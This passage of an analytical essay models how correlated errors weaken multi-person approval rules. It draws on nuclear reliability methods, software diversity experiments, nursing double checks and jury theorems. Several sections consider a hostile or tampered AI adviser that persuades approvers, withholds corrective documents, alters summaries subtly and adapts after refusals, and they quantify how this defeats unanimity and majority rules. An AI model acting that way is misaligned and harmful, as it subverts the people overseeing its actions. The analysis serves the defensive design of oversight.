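Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment reflected a "casual programming process" and that a more disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study at UCLA, in which teams wrote six versions in six programming languages. Among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

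Knight and Leveson replied that this count could not settle the question, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same inputs. They could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for such shared failures. They also argued that its teams had less freedom to differ, because the 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms. They defended the quality of their own programs, which had failed much less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, although they conceded that one of those experiments may have used especially difficult inputs.

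Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence was a NASA-led study in which teams at four universities produced 20 programs using a development method close to UCLA's. Kelly was one of the researchers. The study also found that failures were not independent, but its reported averages suggest a smaller effect. A majority of three versions failed on about 0.02% of inputs, compared with at most about 0.01% if failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson were right that separate authorship does not guarantee independence, but the amount of protection lost seems to vary greatly between projects.

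Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed and a voting system could therefore notice the disagreement. They replied that a system also fails if it gives no result when people need one. Approvers don't benefit from this kind of disagreement because they can only approve or refuse, so all those who are wrong give the same answer.

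The experiment used small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications. They advised holding off on using N-version programming in crucial systems whose safety analysis assumed independence, though they did not conclude that it was useless. They also objected to relying on it for extreme reliability, such as the rate of one failure in a billion hours expected of critical aircraft systems.

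### Defences and what they assume

Separation puts distance, walls or separate power supplies between parts. It works against causes that must spread from one part to another, such as fire and flooding, but not against a design fault already present in every part. The students' programs failed together even though the students worked far apart. Physical barriers also rank well below changes to maintenance among the defences listed in Ma and Kvarfordt's data. That ranking may understate their value, because when a wall contains a fire, there is no shared failure to record.

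Functional diversity means doing the same job in different ways. Many reactors have both electric and steam-driven pumps for emergency feedwater, so that a loss of electricity does not stop them all. This assumes that the two methods have different weaknesses and do not both depend on the same thing, such as a single water tank. Buying a second electric pump from another manufacturer gives less protection, since both pumps would still need electricity.

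Different information sources prevent one bad reading from misleading every safety system. For example, a plant can check for a coolant leak by measuring both pressure and water level. This defence works only if the readings come from separate instruments, because two displays connected to one sensor are only one source. People must also be able to understand the second source and act on it, and Bybit's signers could not easily understand what their hardware devices showed.

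In the reactor data, maintenance and monitoring are the leading defences against complete common-cause failures. They depend on somebody finding the fault before all the parts need to work. Staggered maintenance gives people time to find it, but only if they test the first part properly before working on the second. However, in a study of eight software versions, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that the people who write tests may overlook the same difficulties as the programmers. A company that tests its AI adviser only on requests its own staff find suspicious could have the same problem.

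### Coupling factors among approvers

The NRC groups coupling factors in equipment under design, hardware quality, maintenance, operation and environment. The table below lists a counterpart to each for approvers who rely on the same AI. It also adds two factors, shared control systems and the difficulty of the task.

| Coupling factor | In equipment or software | Between approvers with a shared adviser |
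|---|---|---|
| Design | Every pump has the same weak point | Approvers consult one model, or models of one lineage, with the same blind spot |
| Manufacture and installation | One bad batch supplies every unit | One faulty or tampered installation serves every approver |
| Maintenance | One crew repeats a mistake on each generator | One software update changes everyone's advice |
| Operation | Staff run every unit from one flawed procedure | Approvers use the same playbook or standard question |
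| External environment | Heat or flooding reaches every unit | One deadline puts pressure on every approver |
| Internal environment | Debris in the same water clogs every screen | One misleading file or summary informs every decision |
| Shared control system | One digital controller disables several pumps | One AI system pursues the same aim in separate conversations |
| Difficulty of the task | Separately written programs fail on the same inputs | People and their adviser misjudge the same hard requests |

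## Dependence between people who check the same thing

A checker who trusts a colleague may look less carefully, a problem that doesn't arise between pumps. Specialists in human reliability analysis, who estimate how often people's mistakes will contribute to accidents, have to allow for this. Most still use a model from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which researchers at Sandia National Laboratories developed for nuclear weapons work and later applied to power plants.

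### THERP's five levels

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, start with N, the chance that someone fails at a task considered on its own. They then estimate how much that chance rises if the task just before it has failed. They had mainly one person's successive tasks in mind, but they also apply the model to one person checking another. For two approvers who each wrongly approve 10% of bad requests, it gives these results:

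| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has | With N = 0.1 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

At high dependence the second approver nearly halves the risk, whereas someone who assumed independence would expect a tenfold reduction.

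Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)N. The degree of dependence, a, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1, and plays much the same role as β in the beta-factor model. Dependence raises the chance of joint failure by a larger factor when the checkers are more reliable. If N is 0.01, joint failure is about six times as likely under low dependence as under independence, and about fifty times as likely under high dependence.

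Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. If a taxpayer gives an accountant a false but believable record of expenses, the accountant's return will contain the same falsehood, so dependence is complete. If both prepare separate returns from that record, their arithmetic errors are independent. A taxpayer working alone who adds a column twice in the same direction is likely to repeat a mistake. Adding in the other direction helps, although a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic practically independent, but the same reader will probably misread an ambiguous instruction again.

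The level of dependence between two people therefore varies with the kind of error. Approvers who share an AI adviser could make arithmetic mistakes independently but always make the same mistakes about a contractor's servers.

### Third and fourth checkers

Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker misses 10% of a colleague's errors in routine work with a checklist, 20% without one, and 1% if the checker has to take measurements. They based these figures on their own experience in weapons production and on studies of factory inspectors, who caught between 30% and 90% of defects. The inspectors did worst when 1% of items or fewer were defective.

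In one experiment that Swain and Guttmann cite, inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of the defects in the first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two, for a total of about 75%. Three independent inspections that each caught 45% of the defects present would have found 83%, so the loss from dependence was modest up to that point. Later inspections found much less, and those after the sixth found essentially nothing more. The inspectors knew that it was an experiment and took it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann expected worse results in a power plant, where a third checker may regard the task as make-work. They recommend treating successive checkers as highly dependent and giving no credit for more than two.

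The limit of two matters because the formulas alone would understate the risk. In them, each failure depends only on the one before it, so at high dependence every further approver would nearly halve the risk, and ten approvers would bring it below 0.05%. But if a misleading briefing fools everybody on 5% of bad requests, the risk stays at least 5% however many approvers there are.

SPAR-H, a simpler method from 2005, uses THERP's levels and sets a minimum for each checker after the first. The second checker counts as at least moderately dependent, and the third and fourth as at least highly dependent. Under this rule, three approvers with N = 0.1 would all pass about 1.3% of bad requests, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. Analysts may assume less dependence if they record a compelling reason.

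Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, thought that analysts were using this rule far too widely. The guidance restricts it to people who check an action while standing over the operator's shoulder, and only where their relationship with the operator gives a psychological reason for dependence, as when two colleagues know and trust each other and don't use a form for the check. The rule would not cover three approvers who review a file separately. They may still be dependent, but an analyst would need to give another reason for thinking so.

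Swain and Guttmann describe an over-the-shoulder check that went badly at an assembly plant. The inspector was supposed to look up how tight a bolt should be, then watch the meter on the wrench while the assembler tightened the bolt. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the correct figure. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said so. An analyst who assumed the usual 90% detection rate would have underestimated the chance of failure tenfold. An approver makes the same mistake as the inspector by asking an AI system what to look for in a request that the same system drafted.

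### Dependence as a shared mindset

Whaley and Kelly trace most dependence between substantial human actions to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. They draw on psychological research about how people make sense of events. People's initial view of what is happening affects which facts they notice and how they interpret them. A fact that doesn't fit may make them reconsider, or they may explain it away.

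On this account, the chance of a second failure depends on why the first person failed. An operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button is no more likely than usual to fail at the next action, but one who has misdiagnosed the problem probably will fail again. Similarly, we learn little about the next approver when someone clicks "approve" by accident, but an approver who believes that the contractor's servers are safe may have got that belief from a source the next approver also uses.

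Whaley and Kelly think that independence is the normal case for substantial actions, and that analysts should have to justify assuming dependence. This is the opposite of THERP's presumption for small steps such as turning switches. But they also quote another specialist, Spurgin, who considers actions strongly dependent if they follow from a diagnosis based on the same set of plant indications, or if one procedure couples them. Approvers who rely on the same AI summary meet the first condition, and those who follow the same AI-written checklist meet the second.

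New information can break the dependence if it is enough to change the person's understanding. It may come from an instrument, a colleague or an outsider. Whaley and Kelly's example is a reactor that lost about 2,000 gallons of coolant during a shutdown because a valve had stuck open. The operators noticed and stopped the loss within 17 minutes. Analysts later considered whether, if the operators had missed the loss, they would also have failed to pump in more water. Whaley and Kelly argue that the first failure would not have made the second more likely, because the falling water level would eventually have disrupted the pumps and set off alarms, forcing the operators to think again.

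Changing the approvers or waiting longer is less reliable, since a whole organization can share a mistaken belief. A new approver helps if they bring a fact that the others lack and the shared adviser does not persuade them to disregard it.

*A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events* (Boring, 2015) proposes modelling the conditions that errors share instead of treating one error as the cause of the next. Stress, for example, can build up slowly and persist after an emergency has ended, affecting several tasks. This approach suits approvers who decide privately but receive the same advice. The NRC's IDHEAS-G method, from 2021, similarly examines how a first failure changes the context of later actions.

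### Where the numbers came from

Yang and Park observe that THERP's degrees of dependence never had a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Swain and Guttmann did record some of their reasoning. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint failures look unrealistically rare, and they rejected a division into rough quarters because it put low dependence too far from zero. They chose the present fractions as "interim values" that gave believable answers. Because the levels were chosen to match expert judgement about which results are plausible, they cannot be used as evidence for that judgement.

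Herberger and Boring add that the levels do not cover the range of dependence consistently. The largest gap is between high and complete. Swain and Guttmann left it empty because they thought intermediate values would make little difference. But when N = 0.1, the gap includes all joint failure probabilities between 5.5% and 10%.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the degree of dependence from an experiment in which student operators ran a simulated reactor start-up. They counted how often operators who failed at one action also failed at a later one. The estimates for the eight pairs of actions they list ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14%.

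Each estimate is based on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. One of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed at both actions. Every pair on the list had at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have had an estimate of zero, so the list does not show how common low dependence is.

The researchers also had to assume how often each action would fail without dependence. They used SPAR-H's standard figure of 0.1%, but in their table students failed the earlier action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. For one pair, students failed the later action in about 33% of all trials. Using that rate as the baseline would lower the estimated dependence from 53% to 30%. That baseline is probably too high, because it may include failures caused by earlier mistakes, but 0.1% looks much too low for students.

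More importantly for approvals, these were successive actions by the same person. A student who misunderstands the start-up procedure carries the misunderstanding into the next step, but a second approver may not share it. Yang and Park call the work preliminary and are collecting more data. For now, the results give some reason to doubt THERP's fractions but not enough to replace them, especially for dependence between two people.

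### Double checks of medication

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. This is closer to multi-party authorization than a reactor start-up is, because both nurses check the same medicine and either can stop it from being given.

The measured benefits of double checking are modest. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, a 29% reduction. If the second nurse had worked independently and missed only 10% of errors, the reduction would have been about 90%. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors that the first had let through. That rate falls between high and complete dependence in THERP, which has no level between the two. However,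 some of those errors may have happened after the check, when neither nurse could have caught them. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar benefit, a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double checking.

A weak result can also mean that nobody did the second check properly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that nurses often skip the second check when other work competes for their time, or do not do it independently. A systematic review cited by the intensive-care study found too little evidence to say whether double checks lead to fewer errors than single ones. Most of the comparisons it covered did not define independent double-checking or establish how closely nurses followed it. *Tackling medication errors* also calls the overall effectiveness of double-checking uncertain.

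An organization that looks only at signatures would have the same difficulty with its approvers, because two signatures could come from two separate reviews, or from one review and a colleague who trusted it. To learn how much the second approver contributes, the organization would need to know what that person examined.

### When an extra checker makes things worse

In THERP's model, a second checker adds nothing at complete dependence, but two checkers are never more likely to both fail than one is to fail alone. However, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security, because an extra guard may be an insider who helps the attackers, guards may each leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

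The insider problem depends on what one person can do alone. If one disloyal guard can let attackers in, and each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, ten guards bring the risk to about 1%. This argument is much weaker against raising k, the number of approvals required, because an additional required approver cannot pass a request alone. It is stronger against raising n, the number of eligible approvers, because a longer list gives an attacker more people to recruit. Every new approver may also get access to confidential files.

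Swain and Guttmann considered whether people become careless when they know someone will check their work. They called it a misconception that this carelessness could outweigh the benefit of the check, and knew of no such case in the work they studied. They are probably right when the checkers are independent. Suppose a lone approver approves 10% of bad requests. Two independent approvers would each have to become careless enough to approve about 32% before the pair did no better than the lone approver. At high dependence, 17% would be enough. Sagan's worry about shirking is therefore most serious where approvers already share a source of error, because the second approver adds little protection there to begin with.

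Overconfidence can be dangerous even when everyone reviews as carefully as before. A company may permit riskier requests because three people must approve them, believing that a bad request has a 0.1% chance of passing when the true chance is nearer 5%. Its total risk can then rise, although the panel catches more bad requests than one approver would.

### What carries over to persuasion

THERP and SPAR-H deal with people who make mistakes while trying to run a plant safely. An approver given misleading advice by an AI system may be just as conscientious, and the idea of a shared mindset applies directly. Whaley and Kelly list misleading feedback, hidden symptoms and resemblance to a familiar situation among the things that sustain a false belief. Bybit's signers faced all three, because their screens showed a routine transfer and the company had deliberately made a similar transaction the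 month before.

The loss of vigilance probably carries over to approvers as well, and a good AI adviser could make it worse. If the system filters out most bad requests before the approvers see them, the remaining ones will be rare, and factory inspectors performed worst when defects were rare. The remaining requests will also be the ones the system failed to recognize as bad, so its advice will be least useful on them.

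The assumption that failures are random does not carry over. When THERP gives a checker a 10% chance of missing an error, nobody has selected the error for being easy to miss. Swain and Guttmann's analysis of a calibration job shows how much selection could matter. A technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to adjust three instruments. They estimate a 10% chance that the technician never becomes suspicious if the fault calls for small adjustments, and a 0.1% chance if it calls for large ones. They assume that both kinds of fault are equally common, which gives an average of about 5%. Someone who wanted the fault to go unnoticed would always choose the small one, so the chance would be 10%. Similarly, a persuader can keep a summary close to the truth and change only the part that matters.

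The error rates may also change over time, because a persuader, unlike an equipment fault, can adapt to a refusal. Even a persuader who learns nothing benefits from repeated attempts. If two highly dependent approvers both approve 5.5% of bad requests, and each attempt is independent of the others, then ten attempts give a 43% chance of at least one success. A persuader who finds out why each attempt failed could do better, and might raise both the individual failure rate and the dependence between approvers.

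Nuclear operators can also learn of a mistake from the plant itself. In the coolant example, the water level keeps falling whether or not they notice, and eventually an alarm goes off. Approvers often get no such correction before they decide, because the harm comes only after they consent. If the AI adviser also controls which documents reach them, it can hold back the fact that would have changed their minds. An analyst can still use THERP's range of 1% to 10% to estimate how much honest mistakes might overlap. But both ends of that range are unreliable when the AI is trying to persuade the approvers, because 10% is only the rate at which a single approver fails when nobody is trying to cause the failure.

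## How fast added approvers lose their value

If a rule requires every approver's consent, adding another approver can only make it harder for a bad request to pass, provided that everyone still reviews as carefully as before. How much harder depends on how widely bad requests differ in persuasiveness. If all of them are equally persuasive, each new approver reduces the risk by the same factor. If a few are much more persuasive than the rest, the first two or three approvers stop most of the less persuasive ones, and a fourth or fifth would probably approve whatever remains.

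### When some attempts are more persuasive than others

Suppose nine in ten bad requests are clumsy, and each approver consents to 5% of those. The tenth comes with a convincing story, and each approver consents to 55% of requests like that. Overall, each approver fails on 10% of bad requests. If their errors on any particular request are independent, we can multiply within each kind of request and then take the average. For three approvers this gives

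0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017

So 1.7% of bad requests get through, about 17 times the 0.1% that pᵏ predicts. More than 99% of those that get through come with the convincing story.

The same reasoning works however persuasiveness varies. Let θ stand for an approver's susceptibility to a particular attempt, and let E[ ] mean the average over attempts. One approver fails with probability p = E[θ], and k approvers who are equally susceptible to each attempt all fail with probability E[θᵏ]. The average of a power is never smaller than the power of the average, so

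E[θᵏ] ≥ pᵏ

With two or more approvers, the two sides are equal only if θ is the same for every attempt. For exactly two, the difference is the variance of θ, which is its average squared distance from p:

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

In the example the variance is 0.0225, so two approvers both fail on 3.25% of bad requests instead of 1%.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this result at NASA for separately written programs. Their θ is the share of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on a given input. They proved that programs chosen independently from this population fail independently only if θ is the same for almost every input, and they thought this unlikely in most applications. Keeping programmers or approvers apart does not reduce the variance of θ.

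They also warned against treating a low rate of coincident failure as a sign of independence. They had no data on real populations of programs, so they assumed one in which every program is right on about 99% of inputs and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. In this population, they calculated, two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Five programs taking a majority vote would fail about a hundredth as often as one program, whereas independence would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000.

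*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains the result by noting that if one program fails on an unknown input, that input is probably difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) gives the probability that the second program fails, once the first has failed, as p + Var(θ)/p, which is 32.5% in the approval example.

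E[θᵏ] describes the average panel drawn from a population of possible approvers, so a particular panel may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues note that nobody is likely to know θ for a real system, because estimating it would take many independent attempts at the same task. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing possible situations than for calculating a company's risk.

### The third, fourth and fifth approver

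Pairwise correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two approvers' failures are linked, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always coincide. When both approvers have the same θ for each attempt, ρ = Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)), and if the first fails, the second fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p). THERP's degrees of dependence fit the same formula, so its "high dependence" is a correlation of 0.5 for two equally reliable checkers.

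For more than two approvers, the answer depends on how θ varies and not only on how much. One possibility is that it varies smoothly, with many middling attempts and a few very persuasive ones. A standard way to represent this is the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If g = ρ/(1 − ρ), the joint failure probability is then

p × (p + g)/(1 + g) × (p + 2g)/(1 + 2g) × …

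with one factor for each approver.

Another possibility is a shared shock, a rare event that persuades everyone, while the approvers fail independently the rest of the time. (The beta-factor model for pumps has this form.) With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the shock accompanies one bad request in 91, and each approver passes 9% of the others. The table gives the chance that all the approvers fail, when each of them fails on 10% of bad requests:

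| How susceptibility varies | 2 approvers | 3 approvers | 5 approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (independent) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Smoothly, ρ = 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.50% | 0.061% |
| Shared shock, ρ = 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Smoothly, ρ = 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Shared shock, ρ = 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

With two approvers, the smooth pattern and the shock make joint failure equally likely whenever ρ is the same. With three approvers, no other way of varying θ with the same p and ρ makes joint failure more likely than the shock does. With five approvers and ρ = 0.1, the shock makes joint failure about 18 times as likely as the smooth pattern does.

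We can see what each approver adds by asking how likely they are to pass a bad request that everyone before them has passed:

| How susceptibility varies | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (independent) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Smoothly, ρ = 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 26% | 33% | 38% |
| Smoothly, ρ = 0.5 | 10% | 55% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Shared shock, ρ = 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 62% | 94% | 99% |

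In the smooth case with ρ = 0.1, the fifth approver still stops more than 60% of the bad requests that reach them in this sense. An independent approver would stop 90%, but the fifth signature is probably still worth requiring. Under the shock, the fifth approver stops less than 1%, so a company would gain almost nothing by adding a fourth and fifth signature.

As k grows, θᵏ shrinks towards zero for any attempt with θ below 1, so the joint failure probability falls towards the share of attempts that are certain to persuade everyone. The beta distribution contains no such attempts, so under it the probability falls towards zero, although the fall can be very slow. With ρ = 0.5, ten approvers would still all fail on 1.3% of bad requests. With the shock, the probability never falls below 1.1% when ρ = 0.1.

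The chance that every approver passes an attempt has a floor above zero only if some attempts are certain to persuade each approver. But near-certainty is almost as bad for any panel that a company could realistically assemble. If an attempt persuades each approver with probability 0.95, five approvers will all pass it 77% of the time, and ten will do so 60% of the time.

A misleading summary that every approver reads and none can check is probably closer to the shock pattern. The smooth pattern seems more plausible if each approver questions an AI system separately and its mistakes are partly random. This is a judgement about how the systems work, and a company couldn't make it from the correlation between two approvers.

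### What pairwise correlation leaves open

Jury theorists have studied how much one can conclude from pairwise correlations alone. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, set out a theorem that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992. It says that a majority is right with probability at least

d²/(σ² + d²)

where d is how far the expected number of correct votes exceeds half, and σ² is the variance of that number. One can calculate both from the individual error rates and the pairwise correlations, without knowing anything about threes or fours.

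The same kind of inequality puts a ceiling on unanimous wrongful approval. If σ² is now the variance of the number of approvers who fail, all k fail with probability at most σ²/(σ² + k²(1 − p)²). For three approvers with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the ceiling is 4.3%. As the panel grows it falls towards

ρp/(1 − p + ρp)

which is 1.1% here, the same as the floor that the shock sets. When p is small, this limit is roughly ρp. So knowing ρ does give an organization some guarantee, but a coarse one. Suppose it wants to be sure that at most 0.1% of bad requests get through, and each approver fails on 10%. Even with an unlimited number of approvers, it could guarantee this from the correlations only if ρ were below about 0.009.

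Ladha's bound on the majority's accuracy can also be far too low. Arrhenius and Markström imagine a group in which just over half the members are right on each decision, and every combination of that many members is equally likely to be the correct one. The majority is always right, yet the bound falls to zero as the group grows.

Serguei Kaniovski showed in 2010 why no formula can do much better with this information. Each voter's accuracy and the pairwise correlations do not determine how likely each combination of votes is, as Braha and de Aguiar explain, so Kaniovski calculated the best and worst majority accuracy that fit a given set of figures. For three approvers with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, each pair fails together on 1.9% of bad requests, but all three could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 1.9%. It is 0% if no deception fools more than two approvers, and 1.9% if every deception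 that fools two also fools the third.

To get a single answer, an analyst has to make an assumption about correlations among three or more approvers. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, set all such correlations among jurors to zero and call this "a modeling assumption, not a statement of ignorance". Their formula, applied to wrongful approvals with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, gives 0.37% for three approvers and 0.010% for five. The figure for five under the shock is more than 100 times higher. They also show that a correlation among triples changes a jury's accuracy even when all pairwise correlations stay the same.

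Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture coincident failures, because the chance of such failures probably varies with the input. Measuring only how often pairs of approvers fail together helps an organization evaluate two-person rules, but it helps much less with rules that require three or more approvers.

### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarize correlation is to say how many independent votes would carry as much information as a correlated panel. Suppose k people each estimate something, such as the cost of a data leak, and their errors have the same variance v and the same pairwise correlation ρ. The error of their average has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For m independent people it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

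m = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, three people count as 2.5 independent ones, five as about 3.6 and ten as about 5.3. However many people join, the equivalent number of independent people never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 when ρ = 0.1 and 2 when ρ = 0.5.

The effective number of independent judgements is a good measure for comparing groups whose opinions will be averaged or counted. In simulations of voters on social networks, Braha and de Aguiar found that networks dominated by a few well-connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities. Networks in which people were linked mainly to their neighbours kept a larger effective number of independent judgements.

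Replacing k with the effective number in pᵏ gives the wrong joint failure probability, even for two approvers. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, two approvers count as 1.82 votes, and 0.1 to the power 1.82 is about 1.5%, but both fail on 1.9% of bad requests. The error is much worse in large panels. At the ceiling of ten effective votes, the calculation gives a joint failure probability of 1 in 10 billion, while under the shared shock it is 1 in 91.

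The calculation can also overstate the risk of joint failure. With ρ = 0.5, its estimate never falls below 1%, but under the smooth pattern a large enough panel would fail less often than that. The formula describes the typical size of an average's error, but joint failure depends on the most persuasive attempts, which may be so rare that they hardly affect the average.

### Approvers with different weaknesses

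So far every approver has had the same susceptibility to a given attempt. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams write using deliberately different methods, so that an input which is hard for one method may be easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the two susceptibilities, with averages p_A and p_B, the chance that both fail is

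p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same attempts tend to defeat both approvers. If attempts that defeat one tend not to defeat the other, it is negative, and the pair does better than independent approvers, as the invoice checker and the account checker did.

Suppose half of all bad requests have a technical flaw and the other half a legal one. A lawyer approves 18% of the requests with technical flaws but only 2% of those with legal flaws, and a head of security does the reverse. Each approves 10% of bad requests overall, but both approve only 0.36%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Two lawyers with the same error rates would both approve 1.64%. The mixed pair is also harder to exploit, since a requester who submits only technical flaws would get 3.2% of them past two lawyers but only 0.36% past the lawyer and the head of security.

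An organization cannot assume that the covariance is negative. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson experiment and a negative one from another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call "rather a contrived one". Different approvers can still help when the covariance is positive. If two kinds of approver are equally reliable on average, a mixed pair does at least as well as the average of the two unmixed pairs. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, when methods are otherwise equally good, dividing the programs as evenly as possible among them is best. With three methods and five programs, for example, a 2–2–1 split is better than 3–1–1.

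Diversity among approvers does not make up for one of them being much less reliable. If a company replaced one of the two lawyers with somebody who passed 20% of bad requests of either kind, the pair would pass 2%, which is worse than the two lawyers' 1.64%. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that the advantage of diversity holds for systems in which one working part is enough, and that for majority voting, diverse methods can be worse than a single one. A rule that requires everyone's consent is the first kind of system, because one refusal stops the request, but a 2-of-3 rule is majority voting.

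An AI adviser may help or harm a pair of approvers with different expertise, such as a lawyer and a head of security. If the lawyer consults it only about technical matters, and the head of security only about the law, each still relies on their own knowledge in their own field. But if the head of security also defers to it about security, both may miss a technical flaw that the AI misses.

### Following an adviser some of the time

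We can now put a shared adviser into the model. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, uses a version that Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989. Each approver follows the adviser's recommendation with probability π and otherwise judges alone, and whether one approver follows it has no effect on whether another does. Let p be the chance that an approver who judges alone passes a bad request, and e the chance that the adviser recommends approving it. An approver then wrongly approves with probability

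- p + π(1 − p) if the adviser recommends approval,
- (1 − π)p if it recommends refusal.

The chance that all k approve is therefore

e[p + π(1 − p)]ᵏ + (1 − e)[(1 − π)p]ᵏ

With p = e = 0.1 and π = 0.5, the two individual probabilities are 55% and 5%, the same as in the example of the convincing story, so three approvers again pass 1.7% of bad requests. Here the approvers are persuaded by the adviser's endorsement, and the story may be no better than usual.

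Karge proves that when the adviser and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between two voters is π², where π is the probability that a voter follows the adviser. The probability is squared because the adviser makes two votes correlated only when both voters follow it. Two approvers who each follow the adviser half the time therefore have a correlation of 0.25.

If the adviser's competence differs from theirs, the formula becomes

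ρ = π²e(1 − e)/(μ(1 − μ))

where μ = πe + (1 − π)p is an approver's overall failure rate. Suppose the adviser improves until it is wrong on only 1% of bad requests, while the approvers go on deferring to it half the time. Their correlation falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. But when the adviser does recommend a bad request, each of them is exactly as likely to approve it as before. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the adviser was seldom wrong while somebody was measuring, and not that the approvers would resist it if it were.

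### A hostile adviser raises each approver's risk

Suppose the adviser recommends approving every bad request, either because somebody has tampered with the adviser or because it is pursuing an aim of its own. With p = 0.1 and π = 0.5, each approver fails 55% of the time. If there are three approvers, all of them fail 17% of the time. If there are five, all of them fail 5% of the time.

Their errors are still independent. The adviser behaves the same way every time, so θ doesn't vary and the pairwise correlation is zero. The damage comes entirely from each approver's higher failure rate. An auditor who looked only for correlation would find none and might conclude the rule was working.

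More usually, an organization would face both problems. Suppose the adviser promotes one bad request in ten and is silent about the rest, which the approvers judge without its help. Each approver now passes 14.5% of bad requests, up from 10%. If their errors were independent, three such approvers would together pass 0.3% of bad requests, but they actually pass about 1.8%. The increase from 0.1% to 0.3% comes from each approver's higher error rate. The further increase to 1.8% comes from dependence, because the approvers' extra errors are all on the requests the adviser promotes.

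Adding approvers still helps against a hostile adviser if the approvers sometimes ignore it. At π = 0.5, each added approver nearly halves the risk, but it would take 12 approvers, instead of three, to get the joint failure probability below 0.1%. At π = 0.9 it would take 74, and if everyone always followed the adviser, no number would be enough.

Reducing deference is usually more effective than adding approvers. If three approvers followed the adviser 20% of the time instead of 50%, they would pass 2.2% of the requests it promoted instead of 17%. Six approvers who followed it 50% of the time would still pass 2.8%.

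Rules that don't require everyone on the list to consent are weakened much more. A 3-of-5 rule passes 0.9% of bad requests when the approvers are independent, but 59% with the hostile adviser and π = 0.5, because the requester needs only three consents and gets nearly that many on average. Lengthening the list would raise that share further if the rule still required a majority. Eckhardt and Lee noticed the same effect in software, that on inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong, a majority vote among more programs is more likely to be wrong.

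Karge gives a threshold for π, the probability that an approver follows the adviser, below which a large vote is guaranteed to overcome even a bad adviser. For approvers who are right 90% of the time on their own, the threshold is about 0.44. A unanimity rule has no such threshold, because a single approver who ignores the adviser and judges correctly can stop the request.

### How good a shared adviser has to be

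The discussion so far has focused on bad advice. An approver who defers to an adviser that is wrong less often becomes more accurate, but the group does not necessarily become more accurate as a result. This differs from Estlund's argument that deferring to a better-informed leader typically makes each voter, and therefore the group, more accurate.

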